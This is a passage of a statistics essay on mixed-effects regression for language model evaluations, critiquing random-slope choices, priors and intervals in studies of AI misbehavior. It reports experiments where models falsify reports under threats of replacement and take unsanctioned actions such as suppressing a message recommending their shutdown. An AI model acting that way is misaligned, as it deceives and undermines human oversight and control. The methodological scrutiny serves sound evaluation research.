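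Even with slopes as small as 40 milliseconds, a regression with only random intercepts would, by a rough calculation, have a Type I error rate of about 12%. The argument for selection therefore does not justify leaving out slopes by default.

The threshold for the likelihood ratio tests was 0.2 instead of the usual 0.05. The threshold sets the balance between fit and simplicity, from 0, which would always select the smallest structure, to 1, which would always select the largest. Matuschek and his coauthors thought that 0.05 would penalize complexity too heavily and remove slopes that the data supported. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a widely used score that weighs fit against the number of parameters, corresponds to a threshold of about 0.157 for a single parameter, so 0.2 keeps slightly more terms. Another reason for a lenient threshold is that a variance can't fall below zero,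 which makes the p-values from the ordinary likelihood ratio test too large, by a factor of about two when it tests a single variance.

In a smaller experiment, with 30 participants and 10 items, selection by likelihood ratio tests had more power over a wider range of slope standard deviations, up to about 90 milliseconds. Selection by AIC produced slightly too many false positives there. A simpler structure can therefore help most in small samples, but choosing the right structure is also hardest in them.

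Scandola and Tidoni (2024), in *Reliability and Feasibility of Linear Mixed Models in Fully Crossed Experimental Designs*, reran the original simulation code on 2,000 datasets and found an even larger difference: power was 32.3% for the maximal structure and 47.1% for random intercepts. About 80% of the maximal fits were singular. However, *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* found that unnecessary random terms reduce power relatively little when the two sets of stimuli vary equally. That paper covers the wider family of models that includes logistic regression.

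### A simulation with findings for both camps

Luo and Li (2023), in *A Comparison of Methods for Specifying Optimal Random Effects Structures*, which appeared in the journal *Methodology*, compared the maximal structure with several ways of selecting a smaller one. They simulated numerical outcomes for pupils in schools, with one grouping factor instead of two crossed ones. The slopes had variances of 0.05, 0.25 or 0.5, compared with a noise variance of 1. The results for the effect of a factor that varied within schools, with only ten schools, were:

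| Method | Type I error | Corrected power |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal structure | 5.0% | 67.1% |
| Backward selection, testing every term at each step | 5.1% | 67.1% |
| Forward selection, testing every term at each step | 5.3% | 66.9% |
| Backward selection in a fixed order | 7.3% | 66.9% |
| AIC | 6.1% | 65.2% |
| Bayesian information criterion (BIC) | 7.7% | 62.4% |

Selection gave no more corrected power than the maximal structure, which supports the position of Barr and colleagues, who also used that measure. But careful selection gave no less corrected power either, and Luo and Li recommend forward selection that tests every candidate term when the maximal regression fails to converge. They advise against AIC and BIC, especially in small samples. BIC penalizes extra parameters more heavily than AIC does, so it tends to drop slopes that matter.

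Park and colleagues report better results for both criteria. AIC identified the true structure in 86% of their datasets and BIC in 69%. When BIC was wrong, it nearly always dropped the correlations and kept the slopes, a mistake that has little effect on tests of average effects. But Park and colleagues did not measure Type I error or power, and the slopes in their simulations were mostly large and easy to detect.

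Luo and Li give two reasons why the earlier simulations disagreed. Barr and colleagues drew their variances from a much wider range, so many of their datasets had large slopes. Barr and colleagues also corrected power for differences in Type I error, whereas Matuschek and his coauthors compared uncorrected power. Luo and Li's own simulations never set the slope variance to zero, so they did not test the worst case for the maximal structure.

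They also found that random intercepts were sufficient for a factor that was constant within each school, such as the type of school. With ten schools, the intercept-only regression had a Type I error rate of 5.0%, compared with 8.9% for the maximal regression. Similarly, a misbehavior experiment that compares capability tiers does not need slopes for the threat across language models. If the experiment is crossed, it still needs slopes for the tier across scenarios.

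The second finding is about control variables, whose slopes Barr and colleagues had assumed were optional. With ten schools of ten pupils and a large slope variance for the control, leaving out that slope reduced the corrected power for the main factor from 57.6% to 43.6%, because the omitted variation became noise and made the test too strict. Removing a term can reduce power as well as increase false positives. The loss may differ in logistic regression, which has no residual.

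### What selection can miss

The main objection to selection, raised by Barr and colleagues, is that the selection test may miss a real slope in a small sample. Suppose that the threat experiment has five runs per cell, and that the threat's effect is the same in every scenario but varies across the six language models with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log-odds scale. With a false-report rate of 20%, sampling noise adds a standard deviation of about 0.35 to each language model's estimated effect. A test of the slope variance would detect the variation only about 27% of the time at the 5% level, and about half of the time at the lenient 20% level. A regression without the slope would have a Type I error rate of about 13% instead of 5%, so a variance that is not significant may still be too large to ignore. With 50 runs per cell, the test at the 5% level would detect the slope about 93%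 of the time.

Luo and Li's simulations support the same point. Luo and Li called a slope variance of 0.05 trivial, yet at that value the intercept-only regression produced false positives in 23.6% of experiments.

The danger is greatest for interactions. Scandola and Tidoni simulated experiments in which 15 participants took part in all nine combinations of two three-level factors. The maximal regression had a singular fit about 90% of the time. Software that automatically simplified the random effects avoided this problem, but gave Type I error rates between 59% and 99.9% for the interaction, while the rates for the two main effects stayed close to 5%. This is consistent with Barr's warning that an analyst who simplifies a regression must keep the slope for the combination of factors being tested.

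Scandola and Tidoni propose a compromise that reduces the parameter count without dropping any factor. It replaces the slopes for a factor with a separate intercept for every combination of group and level. In the threat experiment, the terms for scenarios would be `(1 | scenario) + (1 | scenario:threat)`. Each factor then needs one variance and no correlations, however many levels it has. In the simulation with 15 participants, this structure was singular in 0.1% of fits. Its average Type I error rate was 6.3% and its power was 88%, compared with 3.6% and 66% for the maximal structure. In the 12-factor study, it would reduce the parameters per grouping factor from 903 to 13.

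The saving depends on assuming that deviations are equally large at every level of a factor and independent of one another. That may be reasonable for eight calendar dates, but it is less so for a factor with one extreme level. For a factor with only two levels, the compromise has little advantage over a regression without correlations. The two had identical error rates and power in the rerun of the Matuschek simulation.

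### What each side concedes

Bates and colleagues agree that leaving out a necessary slope can lead to overconfident conclusions. They say that if an effect differs reliably between groups, analysts should include the corresponding slope when assessing the average effect. They also accept that the maximal and parsimonious structures could lead to different conclusions in another dataset, although the conclusions did not differ in their own data.

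Matuschek and his coauthors concede that slope variances are rarely exactly zero in psychology, and that larger experiments may support fuller structures than the ones they simulated. They also point out that, in a balanced experiment, the random effects change only the standard error of the estimated average effect, not the estimate itself. This is true for response times, but it carries over poorly to misbehavior experiments because the random effects in a logistic regression can change the coefficient too. Two analysts who use different structures may therefore report different odds ratios.

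Barr and colleagues found that structures chosen from the data performed reasonably well in moderately sized samples if the criteria for removing slopes were cautious. In Barr's later simulations of interactions, the critical slope alone was also enough. A defender of the maximal structure can therefore accept a much smaller regression, as long as the analyst chooses the slopes based on the hypothesis and not their p-values.

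The remaining disagreement is over whether to keep a random slope for the factor under test when the data neither confirm it nor rule it out. Barr and colleagues would keep it and accept some loss of power, whereas Bates and colleagues would remove it and accept some risk of a false positive. Oberpriller and colleagues lean toward removing it. They advise analysts who are unsure to start with random intercepts and add slopes if diagnostics and simulated likelihood ratio tests support them.

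Matuschek and his coauthors suggest that researchers who want a strictly confirmatory test explore one dataset and test the hypothesis on another. They say they do not want to replace one dogma with another, and they ask researchers to publish their data and code so that readers can check whether a different structure would change the result.

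## Bayesian priors as an alternative to removing terms

When the data neither confirm nor rule out a random slope, a Bayesian regression lets the analyst keep it without relying on the data alone to estimate its variance. The analyst gives every parameter a prior distribution, which describes which values are plausible before the experiment is run. The software combines the priors with the likelihood of the data to produce a posterior distribution. The middle 95% of the posterior for the threat's average effect is that effect's 95% credible interval.

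Eager and Roy (2017), in *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible*, recommend this approach to linguists whose regressions fail to converge. They give each coefficient a normal prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. For the standard deviation of each random effect, they use a half-normal prior with a scale of 1, which is the positive half of a normal curve centered on zero. About 95% of this prior lies below 1.96. If the threat's slopes had a standard deviation of 1.96, a scenario one standard deviation above average would have seven times the average odds ratio, so the prior excludes very little that is realistic. For the correlations, they use an LKJ prior, which favors values near zero. With one intercept and one slope, it makes a correlation of 0.95 about a tenth as probable as a correlation of zero.

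The R package brms accepts formulas in lme4's notation, so the maximal regression for the threat experiment needs only a few extra lines:

```
brm(false_report ~ 1 + threat
      + (1 + threat | scenario)
      + (1 + threat | language_model),
    data = runs, family = bernoulli(),
    prior = c(prior(normal(0, 2), class = "Intercept"),
              prior(normal(0, 2), class = "b"),
              prior(normal(0, 1), class = "sd"),
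              prior(lkj(2), class = "cor")))
```

The package cuts off the prior for standard deviations at zero, which makes it half-normal.

### Partial pooling

Suppose that the threat has an average effect of 1.10 on the log-odds, an odds ratio of 3. In the sales report scenario, the runs on their own give an effect of 2.30, an odds ratio of 10. The regression's estimate for this scenario lies between the two, a compromise known as partial pooling. The scenario's own result gets the weight

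w = t² / (t² + s²),

where t is the standard deviation of the slopes across scenarios and s is the standard error of the scenario's own result. The average gets the remaining weight, 1 − w.

With five runs per cell, each scenario has 30 runs with the threat and 30 without. At a false-report rate of about 20%, s² is 2/(30 × 0.16) = 0.42. If t is 0.8, then w = 0.64/(0.64 + 0.42), or about 0.61, and the estimate for the sales report is

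1.10 + 0.61 × (2.30 − 1.10) = 1.83,

an odds ratio of 6.2. With 50 runs per cell, the weight rises to 0.94 and the odds ratio to 9.3. A scenario with little data therefore moves a long way toward the average, and one with a lot of data hardly moves.

If t is zero, w is zero and every scenario gets the average effect, as in a regression without random slopes. As t becomes very large, w approaches 1 and the estimates approach those from analyzing each scenario separately. lme4 uses the same weighting but with a single estimate of t. When that estimate is zero, the fit is singular and the estimated effect is the same in every scenario, even if the data are also compatible with a t of 0.5. A Bayesian regression averages over all plausible values of t, so uncertainty about t widens the interval for the average effect.

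Researchers have used partial pooling with very few groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which novices attempted five laboratory tasks with either a language model or only the internet. The analysts fitted one regression with independent task effects and another that partially pooled them, both with random effects for each participant's skill. They chose the partially pooled model because it better predicted observations left out of the fit.

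### Why the prior matters with five language models

With five language models, the data contain only five effects from which to estimate t, so the prior has a strong influence. In the medical sycophancy study by Ping and colleagues, for example, the five recalculated effects of one fabricated source had an average of −0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.73. If one ignores the small sampling error in each effect, the interval for the average odds ratio depends on the prior for t as follows:

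| Prior on t | 95% credible interval for the average odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Uniform above zero | 0.19 to 2.06 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.27 to 1.45 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.32 to 1.20 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.86 |

Every row uses the same data, but only the last interval excludes an odds ratio of 1. The narrowest prior reduces the estimate of t from 0.73 to about 0.37 because it assigns almost no probability to standard deviations above 0.3. If 50 language models had the same average and spread, the prior with a scale of 1 would give an interval of 0.51 to 0.76 and the prior with a scale of 0.1 would give 0.53 to 0.73, so the choice of prior would hardly matter.

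Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommended a uniform prior on the standard deviation, or the half-t family when there are few groups, and warned of serious problems with the inverse-gamma priors that were popular as supposedly neutral choices. By 2018, according to the post *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* on his blog, he and his colleagues had come to favor a half-normal prior with a scale of 1. *Hierarchical priors*, a guide from the makers of Stan, a program for Bayesian computation, warns that priors with wide tails can have too much influence when there are only a handful of groups. The first row of the table shows this effect, since the uniform prior allows enormous values of t that data from five language models can't rule out.

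For misbehavior experiments, a prior scale of 1 is a reasonable starting point. In the medical study, the standard deviation across language models was 0.73 for the effect of one source and 0.65 for that of claiming to be a physician. A prior scale of 0.1 would make both values practically impossible. With so few groups, a paper should report the result under at least two priors.

### Can priors rescue an overparameterized regression?

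Bates and colleagues hold that weak priors don't cure an overparameterized regression. They refitted the maximal structure for the experiment on spoken instructions in Stan, with an LKJ prior on the correlations and a uniform prior on the standard deviations. The average effects were nearly identical to those from lme4, and the Bayesian regression gave no good evidence for the same variances and correlations that their reduction procedure had removed. They concluded that these terms should be left out for parsimony. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* notes that maximal structures usually converge in a Bayesian regression, but that whether it makes sense to fit them is a separate question.

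Eager and Roy dispute that a failed fit shows the random-effects structure is too rich. They simulated unbalanced yes-no data from 30 to 60 people, who averaged 20 to 30 responses each. The regression had one two-level and one three-level factor, and every slope truly varied. lme4 failed to converge in 82% of these datasets, even with a loosened convergence criterion. Stan, with the priors described above, almost never failed. When lme4 did converge, its estimates of the average effects had larger errors than Stan's. Eager and Roy also applied the principal components test that Bates and colleagues recommend to 177 of the converged logistic fits. The test found too few dimensions in 173 of them, even though all the dimensions were present in the simulated population.

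The same difficulty arose with real speech perception data in *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data* (2016). lme4 converged only after the researchers removed every random effect except the intercept for each participant. The Bayesian regression converged with all the random effects included and gave evidence of variation in each one.

These results show that a failed fit is poor evidence that slopes don't vary, but not that the data contained enough information to estimate the slopes. In the simulations by Eager and Roy, the slope standard deviations ranged from 0 to 0.5, so many were small, and 20 to 30 yes-no responses give little information about one person's slope. Their datasets were also severely unbalanced. With nearly balanced yes-no data, which are more like the data from the threat experiment, lme4 failed in only 7% of cases.

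The objection from Bates and colleagues is strongest when a researcher wants to interpret a variance or correlation. If the data contain no information about it, the posterior matches the prior, and the sampler gives no warning because the computation ran correctly. For a claim about the average effect, however, the regression needs only a realistic range for t, which can come from outside the experiment. If the threat's slopes had standard deviations between 0.5 and 1 in several earlier experiments, a team could use a prior concentrated on that range. Such a prior adds evidence that a weak prior lacks, but it can mislead if the new scenarios vary much more than the old ones.

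Unnecessary slopes still reduce power when they have priors, because the posterior for t always includes positive values that widen the interval. A tighter prior reduces this loss but makes the interval more likely to be too narrow when the effect does vary.

### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has built a free package for Bayesian analysis of language model evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends the package especially for expensive evaluations with fewer than 20 observations each. The package samples from the posterior with four independent chains, which should all end up covering the same region of parameter values. To check this, the analyst computes R̂, a ratio that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and should be close to 1.

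One example from Luettgau and colleagues shows how much a narrow prior can matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions correctly. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation of these two results is about 1.26. The researchers gave the standard deviation across domains a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1, under which values above 0.3 have a probability of less than 0.3%. With 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions, the prior barely affects the estimate for either domain, but it strongly affects the interval for overall performance because the sample contains only two domains.

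Another example estimates the effect of reasoning effort on four language models' performance in GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Every combination of language model and difficulty level has its own slope, but the slopes are not partially pooled because each has a separate prior mean instead of a shared average. More effort helped o3-mini at all three difficulty levels and o1 on all but the hard tasks. The other two models ran at only one level of effort, so their data contain no information about the slope. Their posteriors therefore repeat the prior, and their intervals included zero only because the prior was centered there.

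Language models tended to either pass a GAIA task on every attempt or fail it on every attempt. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the success rate vary more than an ordinary logistic regression would predict, and it fitted the data better. A beta-binomial may also suit misbehavior that occurs in nearly all runs of some cells and almost none of others.

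HiBayES can fit crossed random slopes, but not with its built-in regressions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's package documentation, *Statistical Models*, the built-in hierarchical regressions have two or three levels of nested groups. The built-in regression for experimental factors allows interactions but is not hierarchical, so it treats groups as fixed. For the threat experiment, an analyst would have to write a custom regression in NumPyro, the Python library that HiBayES uses.

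*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical regressions in HiBayES with simpler methods. Its abstract reports that, on an agentic benchmark, the regressions' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters. This stability is useful, but a strong prior can also produce it, so stability alone doesn't show that the intervals have the right width.

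### A Bayesian regression without random slopes

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute used HiBayES for their April 2026 study, which varied 12 factors across 628,653 runs from 23 language models. Each of the 11 environments contains an opportunity for unsanctioned behavior, such as suppressing a message that recommends shutting down the AI. Six of the factors are "strategic", meaning they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals. Examples are a conflict between its goals and those of humans, a threat to replace it, and human review of its actions. The other six include the date and the instructions on how independently to act.

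For language model M in environment E, the regression is

logit P(unsanctioned action) = b(M,E) + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the 12 factors and c₁ to c₁₂ are their effects. The priors are

b(M,E) ~ Normal(−3, 3) and c ~ Normal(0, 1).

The first prior implies a typical baseline rate of about 5% but allows almost any rate. For a factor with two values, the second prior gives a 95% probability that the odds ratio is between 1/16 and 16.

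Each pair of a language model and an environment has its own intercept, so the regression can represent any pattern of baseline rates. But when it pools several language models or environments, it uses one set of factor effects for all of them. The priors limit the size of these shared effects, but no parameter describes how much an effect varies across environments or language models. In this respect, the pooled regression resembles a regression with only random intercepts, even though it is Bayesian.

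The number of runs varied widely between language models, from 7,557 for GPT-5 to 60,281 for Llama 3.3 70B. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore re-weighted the data so that each language model in a pooled fit counted equally. They also gave less weight to environments that were variations of one base scenario. Each environment in a group of n variations received a weight of 1/√n, so each of the three variations on a corporate email assistant counted for about 0.6. The total weight stayed equal to the number of runs.

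Järviniemi and colleagues call the re-weighting "somewhat unprincipled" but prefer it to letting the most heavily sampled pairs dominate. Re-weighting changes which language models and environments determine the average, but it doesn't account for how few there are. The regression still treats the weighted runs as independent evidence about a single shared effect.

In some fits, the four chains did not all converge, so Järviniemi and colleagues discarded the chains that had a lower likelihood than the best one. Disagreement between chains is normally a warning about the whole fit, and discarding some of them hides that warning. The damage is probably limited here, because a logistic regression with normal priors on all its coefficients has a posterior with only one peak, which the discarded chains had most likely failed to reach. With random slopes, however, the posterior can be more complicated,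 and the chain with the highest likelihood may not represent most of it.

In a footnote, Järviniemi and colleagues describe a regression they consider more principled. Each language model would have a general sensitivity to each factor, and its sensitivity in a particular environment would come from a distribution centered on that value. A very large sample from one environment would then count as a single observation of the general sensitivity. They did not use this regression because narrow posteriors would require many more environments. But if 11 environments are too few for a narrow posterior, a wide one more accurately describes what the experiment shows about other environments.

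The regression in the footnote would also need a random slope for each environment, shared by all language models. Without it, the regression treats deviations in the same environment as unrelated across language models, even though an environment can make a factor unusually effective for several of them at once.

### How much the effects vary

Järviniemi and colleagues also fitted a separate regression to each of the 253 pairs of a language model and an environment. These fits don't assume that effects are shared across pairs, so they show how consistent the effects are. Where a goal instruction or goal conflict had a significant effect, it was in the expected direction in 92% of fits. The effects of threats and of statements about the privacy of the model's reasoning were less consistent, and those of human oversight and the action's efficacy were weaker still.

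The 92% leaves out pairs without a significant effect. In 74 of the 253 pairs, the language model never took the unsanctioned action, so the data could not show an effect in either direction. Goal conflict also varied in only nine of the 11 environments, which come from four base scenarios.

The size of the effect varies much more than its direction. In the pooled results, goal conflict had especially large effects on the three Claude 4.5 language models, and Järviniemi and colleagues traced these effects mainly to one environment. In that environment, a user asks an email assistant to send a message opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the unsanctioned action is failing to send it. The Claude 4.5 models practically always sent the message when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which may be a reasonable response to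 a tense situation.

A pooled effect can rest on little evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 took the unsanctioned action in 532 of 8,307 runs, 344 in the chip-purchase environment and 188 in one version of the corporate email scenario. It never took the action in the other nine environments, so its estimated sensitivity to goal conflict depends on two environments.

Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the analysis without four environments where the behavior could have an innocent explanation, including the chip purchase. The effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts became much smaller in the two more capable of their four groups of language models, while most other effects changed little. The effects of other factors varied by developer. Adding irrelevant content to the environment increased unsanctioned behavior in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, and had almost no effect on Google's.

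### Which intervals are too narrow

The intervals for the four capability groups are probably much too narrow for claims about other environments, especially for goal instructions and goal conflict in the two more capable groups. Going by the published counts, chance variation between runs would give the effect of goal conflict in the most capable group a standard error of about 0.03. That group has six language models, and the factor varied in four base scenarios. If its effect varied as much as the threat's does in the example experiment, with standard deviations of 0.8 across scenarios and 0.6 across language models, the standard error would be

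√(0.8²/4 + 0.6²/6) = 0.47.

The 95% interval for the odds ratio would then extend by a factor of 2.5 in each direction, instead of about 1.06. Treating the six language models as fixed would remove only the second term and leave a standard error of 0.40. The standard deviations are invented, but the large change after removing four environments suggests the real variation is substantial.

The intervals for individual language models have the same problem, because those fits also share one set of effects across environments. Intervals from the 253 separate fits don't have this problem, as long as readers apply each one only to its own language model and environment.

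The conclusion that goal instructions and goal conflicts tend to increase unsanctioned behavior still holds. It is based on the direction of the separate effects, which was about as consistent without the four ambiguous environments. Explicit instructions in the system prompt also had fairly consistent effects. The average sizes of these effects in new environments are much less certain.

Oversight and efficacy may still matter in some cases despite their small pooled effects, because opposing effects can cancel out in an average. Likewise, the pooled effect of irrelevant content doesn't show how such content affects any one developer's language models.

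The trend for more capable language models to be more sensitive to goal conflict has the weakest support. Järviniemi and colleagues describe it as "some evidence" and report substantial variation between language models. The trend depends largely on how recent Claude models behave in the chip-purchase environment. Järviniemi and colleagues have published their transcripts, so other researchers could fit random slopes by environment and check whether the trend holds under several priors on the slope variance.

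## Whether a few language models can be treated as a random sample

An analyst who treats language models as a random factor assumes that the models tested are exchangeable draws from a larger population. That is, before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect one model to respond more strongly than another, or any two to be more alike than any other two. Real experiments rarely come close to meeting this assumption, because researchers test a handful of models that are popular, cheap or easy to access, and several often come from the same company.

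Scenarios aren't a random sample either, since researchers write them and keep the ones that work. But an experiment usually has dozens or hundreds of scenarios and only three to ten language models, so the lack of random sampling matters more for the models.

### Fixed or random

A fixed treatment gives each language model its own coefficient for the effect of the threat and assumes nothing about a wider population of models. The main technical argument for it is that a few groups give a poor estimate of a variance. If the true standard deviation of the threat's effect across language models is 0.6, the estimate from six models will fall between 0.24 and 0.96 in 95% of experiments, even with unlimited runs per model. Ecologists often require at least five groups for a random factor. Oberpriller and colleagues note that the usual minimum is 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology,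 and they knew of no systematic study behind any of these numbers.

Many readers also care about particular systems. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) uses fixed effects for the retrieval systems it compares and random effects for the datasets, which suits someone choosing among those systems. Another advantage of fixed effects, according to Gomes (2022) in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, is that they discourage users from generalizing to groups outside the study.

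The argument for random effects is that many papers generalize beyond the few language models they test. Supporting the claim that threats make language models falsify reports, for example, requires an estimate of how much the effect varies between models. Leaving that variance out amounts to assuming it is zero. A rough estimate is better than that assumption, as long as the test accounts for the estimate's uncertainty.

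Gomes simulated datasets with three, five or ten groups and found that having few groups did little harm to the estimates of other effects. But those effects were the same in every group, so the simulations don't cover a threat that affects some language models more than others. Oberpriller and colleagues let the effect vary between groups, which were mountains in their simulations. A regression that ignored the mountains had a Type I error rate of about 20% when the effect varied a little and 80% when it varied more.

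Their advice to switch to fixed effects after a singular fit involves two steps. They estimated a separate coefficient for each mountain, then used a bootstrap to calculate the average effect and its standard error from those coefficients. The second step lets the result apply to other mountains. An analyst could misread the advice and skip this step by fitting fixed effects for six language models and reporting only the noise around their average.

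Adding a random intercept for each language model isn't enough to show whether an effect extends to other language models. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests how well language models distinguish what they read from what they generated, treats its six language models as fixed and then repeats the analysis with a random intercept for each. It describes the second analysis as more conservative because that analysis treats the six as a sample. However, each language model was tested in both memory conditions, so the analysis would need a random slope for memory to show whether the memory effect extends to others.

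### These language models, others like them, and future ones

The right treatment depends on which language models the claim is about. In the threat experiment, the estimated odds ratio of 3 has a different interval for each kind of claim:

| Claim | Sources of uncertainty | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect in these six language models | Scenarios, runs | 2.0 to 4.4 |
| Average effect in language models like these | Scenarios, runs, language models | 1.5 to 5.9 |
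| Effect in one new language model of this kind | All of the above, plus its own deviation | 0.6 to 16 |

The last row applies to a company about to adopt a seventh language model. The threat very probably increases false reports on average, but in that model it could have little effect or even reduce them. The phrase "of this kind" also needs a definition. If all six models are chat systems from American companies, the data don't show how Chinese open-weight models differ from them.

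No random effect covers future language models, because developers change how they train models in response to known failures. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) measured how often language models comfort a user instead of giving the practical help requested. The rate fell from 32.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 2.3% for its successor, GPT-5.4-mini, and from 17.0% for GPT-4o to zero for GPT-5.4. A distribution fitted to the older models would have badly mispredicted the newer ones. Claims about future models therefore depend on an assumption about trends in training, which researchers should state.

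### Capability tiers in the goal-displacement benchmark

Ariel and Laban call this failure goal displacement. In one example, a person with newly diagnosed type 1 diabetes and no insurance asks how to afford insulin. A reply with this failure reassures the person for several sentences and mentions that programs exist, without naming one. The benchmark has 230 scenarios, and 130 of them are "traps" that contain a hard constraint, such as the lack of insurance. Eighteen language models answered each scenario once, and Ariel and Laban scored the replies.

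To test whether displacement depends on capability, Ariel and Laban sorted the language models into four tiers and fitted

logit P(displacement) = b₀ + tier + trap type + S₀,

where S₀ is a random intercept for the scenario. The effect of tier was overwhelming (χ² = 154.29 with three degrees of freedom, p < 10⁻³²). They left out a random intercept for the language model because each tier has only three to seven of them. They argue that the intercept would be partly confounded with tier and make the test "overly conservative".

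But as with the tiers in the threat experiment, differences among language models in the same tier are the yardstick for differences between tiers. If language models vary widely for reasons unrelated to capability, any division into four groups will produce unequal averages. Without the intercept, the regression treats 130 replies from GPT-4o-mini as 130 independent pieces of evidence about the middle tier. The individual rates show how far this is from the truth:

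| Tier | Displacement rates of the individual language models (%) | Tier rate (%) | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 17.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 to 3.9 |
| Middle | 0, 0.8, 2.3, 32.3 | 8.8 | 6.7 to 11.6 |
| Large open-weight | 5.4, 8.5, 13.9, 15.4 | 10.8 | 8.4 to 13.7 |
| Small open-weight | 13.1, 20.0, 37.7 | 23.6 | 19.9 to 28.3 |

No language model in the frontier or middle tier has a rate inside its tier's interval. The middle tier's average comes almost entirely from GPT-4o-mini.

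The confounding is only partial, as Ariel and Laban say, so a random intercept is possible. Eighteen language models in four tiers leave 14 degrees of freedom for estimating variation within tiers. Giving every language model a fixed coefficient would make it impossible to estimate a separate effect of tier.

A rough test, which is not in the paper, treats each language model as a single observation. On the log-odds scale, with 0.5 added to each count because five language models had no failures, the variation between tiers is 5.3 times the variation within them (F with 3 and 14 degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.01). The comparable figure from the published test is about 51 (154.29/3). With percentages instead of log-odds, the ratio is 3.2 and p is about 0.06. The data therefore give moderate evidence that tier matters, but how strong it is depends on the scale.

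The evidence for the order of the tiers is even weaker. Of the six pairs of tiers, only frontier and small open-weight differ significantly after a Bonferroni correction. With only three small and four large open-weight language models, the odds for those two tiers would have to differ about tenfold to reach significance even without a correction. The observed odds ratio is about 2.5.

Even 14 degrees of freedom may be too many, because the 18 language models come from only eight developers. The two outliers, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are from the same company and generation, and two of the three small open-weight models are versions of Llama.

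Ariel and Laban also report better evidence for the link with capability. Among the 15 language models with a public score on Chatbot Arena, which ranks systems by users' votes, those with higher scores had less displacement (rank correlation −0.71, p = 0.003). This test counts each language model once, but it also does not account for shared developers. Treating the language models as fixed, as Ariel and Laban do, is appropriate for another question, whether these 18 language models fail on different types of scenario. GPT-4o-mini failed 52.3% of traps without emotional distress and 12.3% of those with it, while Llama 3 8B failed 21.5% and 53.8%, respectively.

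*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the missing random effect for language models, treating them as "participants" when it compares open-source with proprietary systems. It found no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.58).

### Language model families in two multilingual studies

Exchangeability is more plausible when the regression accounts for known similarities between models. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* gives a random intercept to each of nine families, such as Qwen or Gemma, and another to each of 35 base models within them, so that a family with many versions doesn't count as many independent observations. After allowing for size and other features, the standard deviation on the log-odds scale was 1.31 for families and 0.73 for models within a family, so about three quarters of the remaining variation between base models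 lies between families.

This greatly reduces the effective sample. If the families were equally large, the variance of the overall average would be about

1.31²/9 + 0.73²/35 = 0.206.

A sample of only about 11 unrelated language models with the same total variance would give the same precision. Adding a sixth version of Qwen therefore improves precision much less than adding a model from a new developer.

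The study also clearly defines its population as open-weight, instruction-tuned models that are not built from many specialized subnetworks. However, its random effects are all intercepts. Larger models depended less on how much text exists in a human language (−0.265 per standard deviation of each variable, with a standard error of 0.024). That standard error is close to 0.58/√690 = 0.022, where 0.58 is the standard deviation for pairings of a language model with a human language and 690 is the number of pairings, so the test in effect treats the pairings as independent. Random slopes for the amount of text would allow its effect to vary between language models for reasons other than size. An effect 11 times its standard error would probably still be distinguishable from zero with those slopes included, but the weaker interactions might not be.

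The seven language models in *DEPART* come from four developers, and the regression has no term for model family. Its only random slope by language model is for how finely a tokenizer splits words. The researchers omitted other slopes because they reasoned that the remaining predictors describe only the human language, and that letting their effects vary by language model would imply that each model "has its own typology". Pilot fits with these slopes did not predict held-out languages better.

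This reasoning has two weaknesses. First, a language model trained mainly on Indian languages may well depend less on the amount of English-style web text available, and *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* found that dependence on such resources varies with size. Second, the most important predictor in *DEPART* measures how closely a language model's internal representation of a language resembles its representation of English, so it differs between language models as well as between human languages and could have had its own slope.

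The omission probably doesn't overturn the main result. On reasoning tasks, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised accuracy by 9.4 percentage points. If this effect varied across models as much as the tokenizer effect, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, the variation would add 5.8/√7 = 2.2 points to the uncertainty with seven models. The effect would still be more than three times its standard error. The actual variation would be hard to estimate, since the researchers say that the prior strongly shrinks even the slopes they included.

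### Cluster-robust errors and estimating equations

Some analysts avoid random effects altogether. They fit an ordinary logistic regression and then correct its standard errors for clustering. The correction adds up the residuals within each cluster before squaring them. If all the runs of one scenario miss the prediction in the same direction, their sum is large and the standard error grows. In matrix form, the variance is

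A⁻¹BA⁻¹,

where A is the information in the data under independence and B is the sum of the squared cluster totals. The repeated A⁻¹ gives the "sandwich" estimator its name.

The method allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster but assumes that different clusters are independent. Clustering on scenarios therefore accounts for variation between scenarios but not for the fact that one language model answered all of them. Ariel and Laban used such a regression to check their test of tier, but they clustered on scenarios, so the check, like the original test, does not account for the shared model.

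Clustering on language models ignores the correlation between results from the same scenario, and it leaves too few clusters. With six language models and no small-sample adjustment, the estimated variance of an average effect is about a sixth too small. The usual normal cutoff then gives false positives in about 13% of experiments with no true effect. Analysts can cluster on both factors, but that requires many scenarios and many language models.

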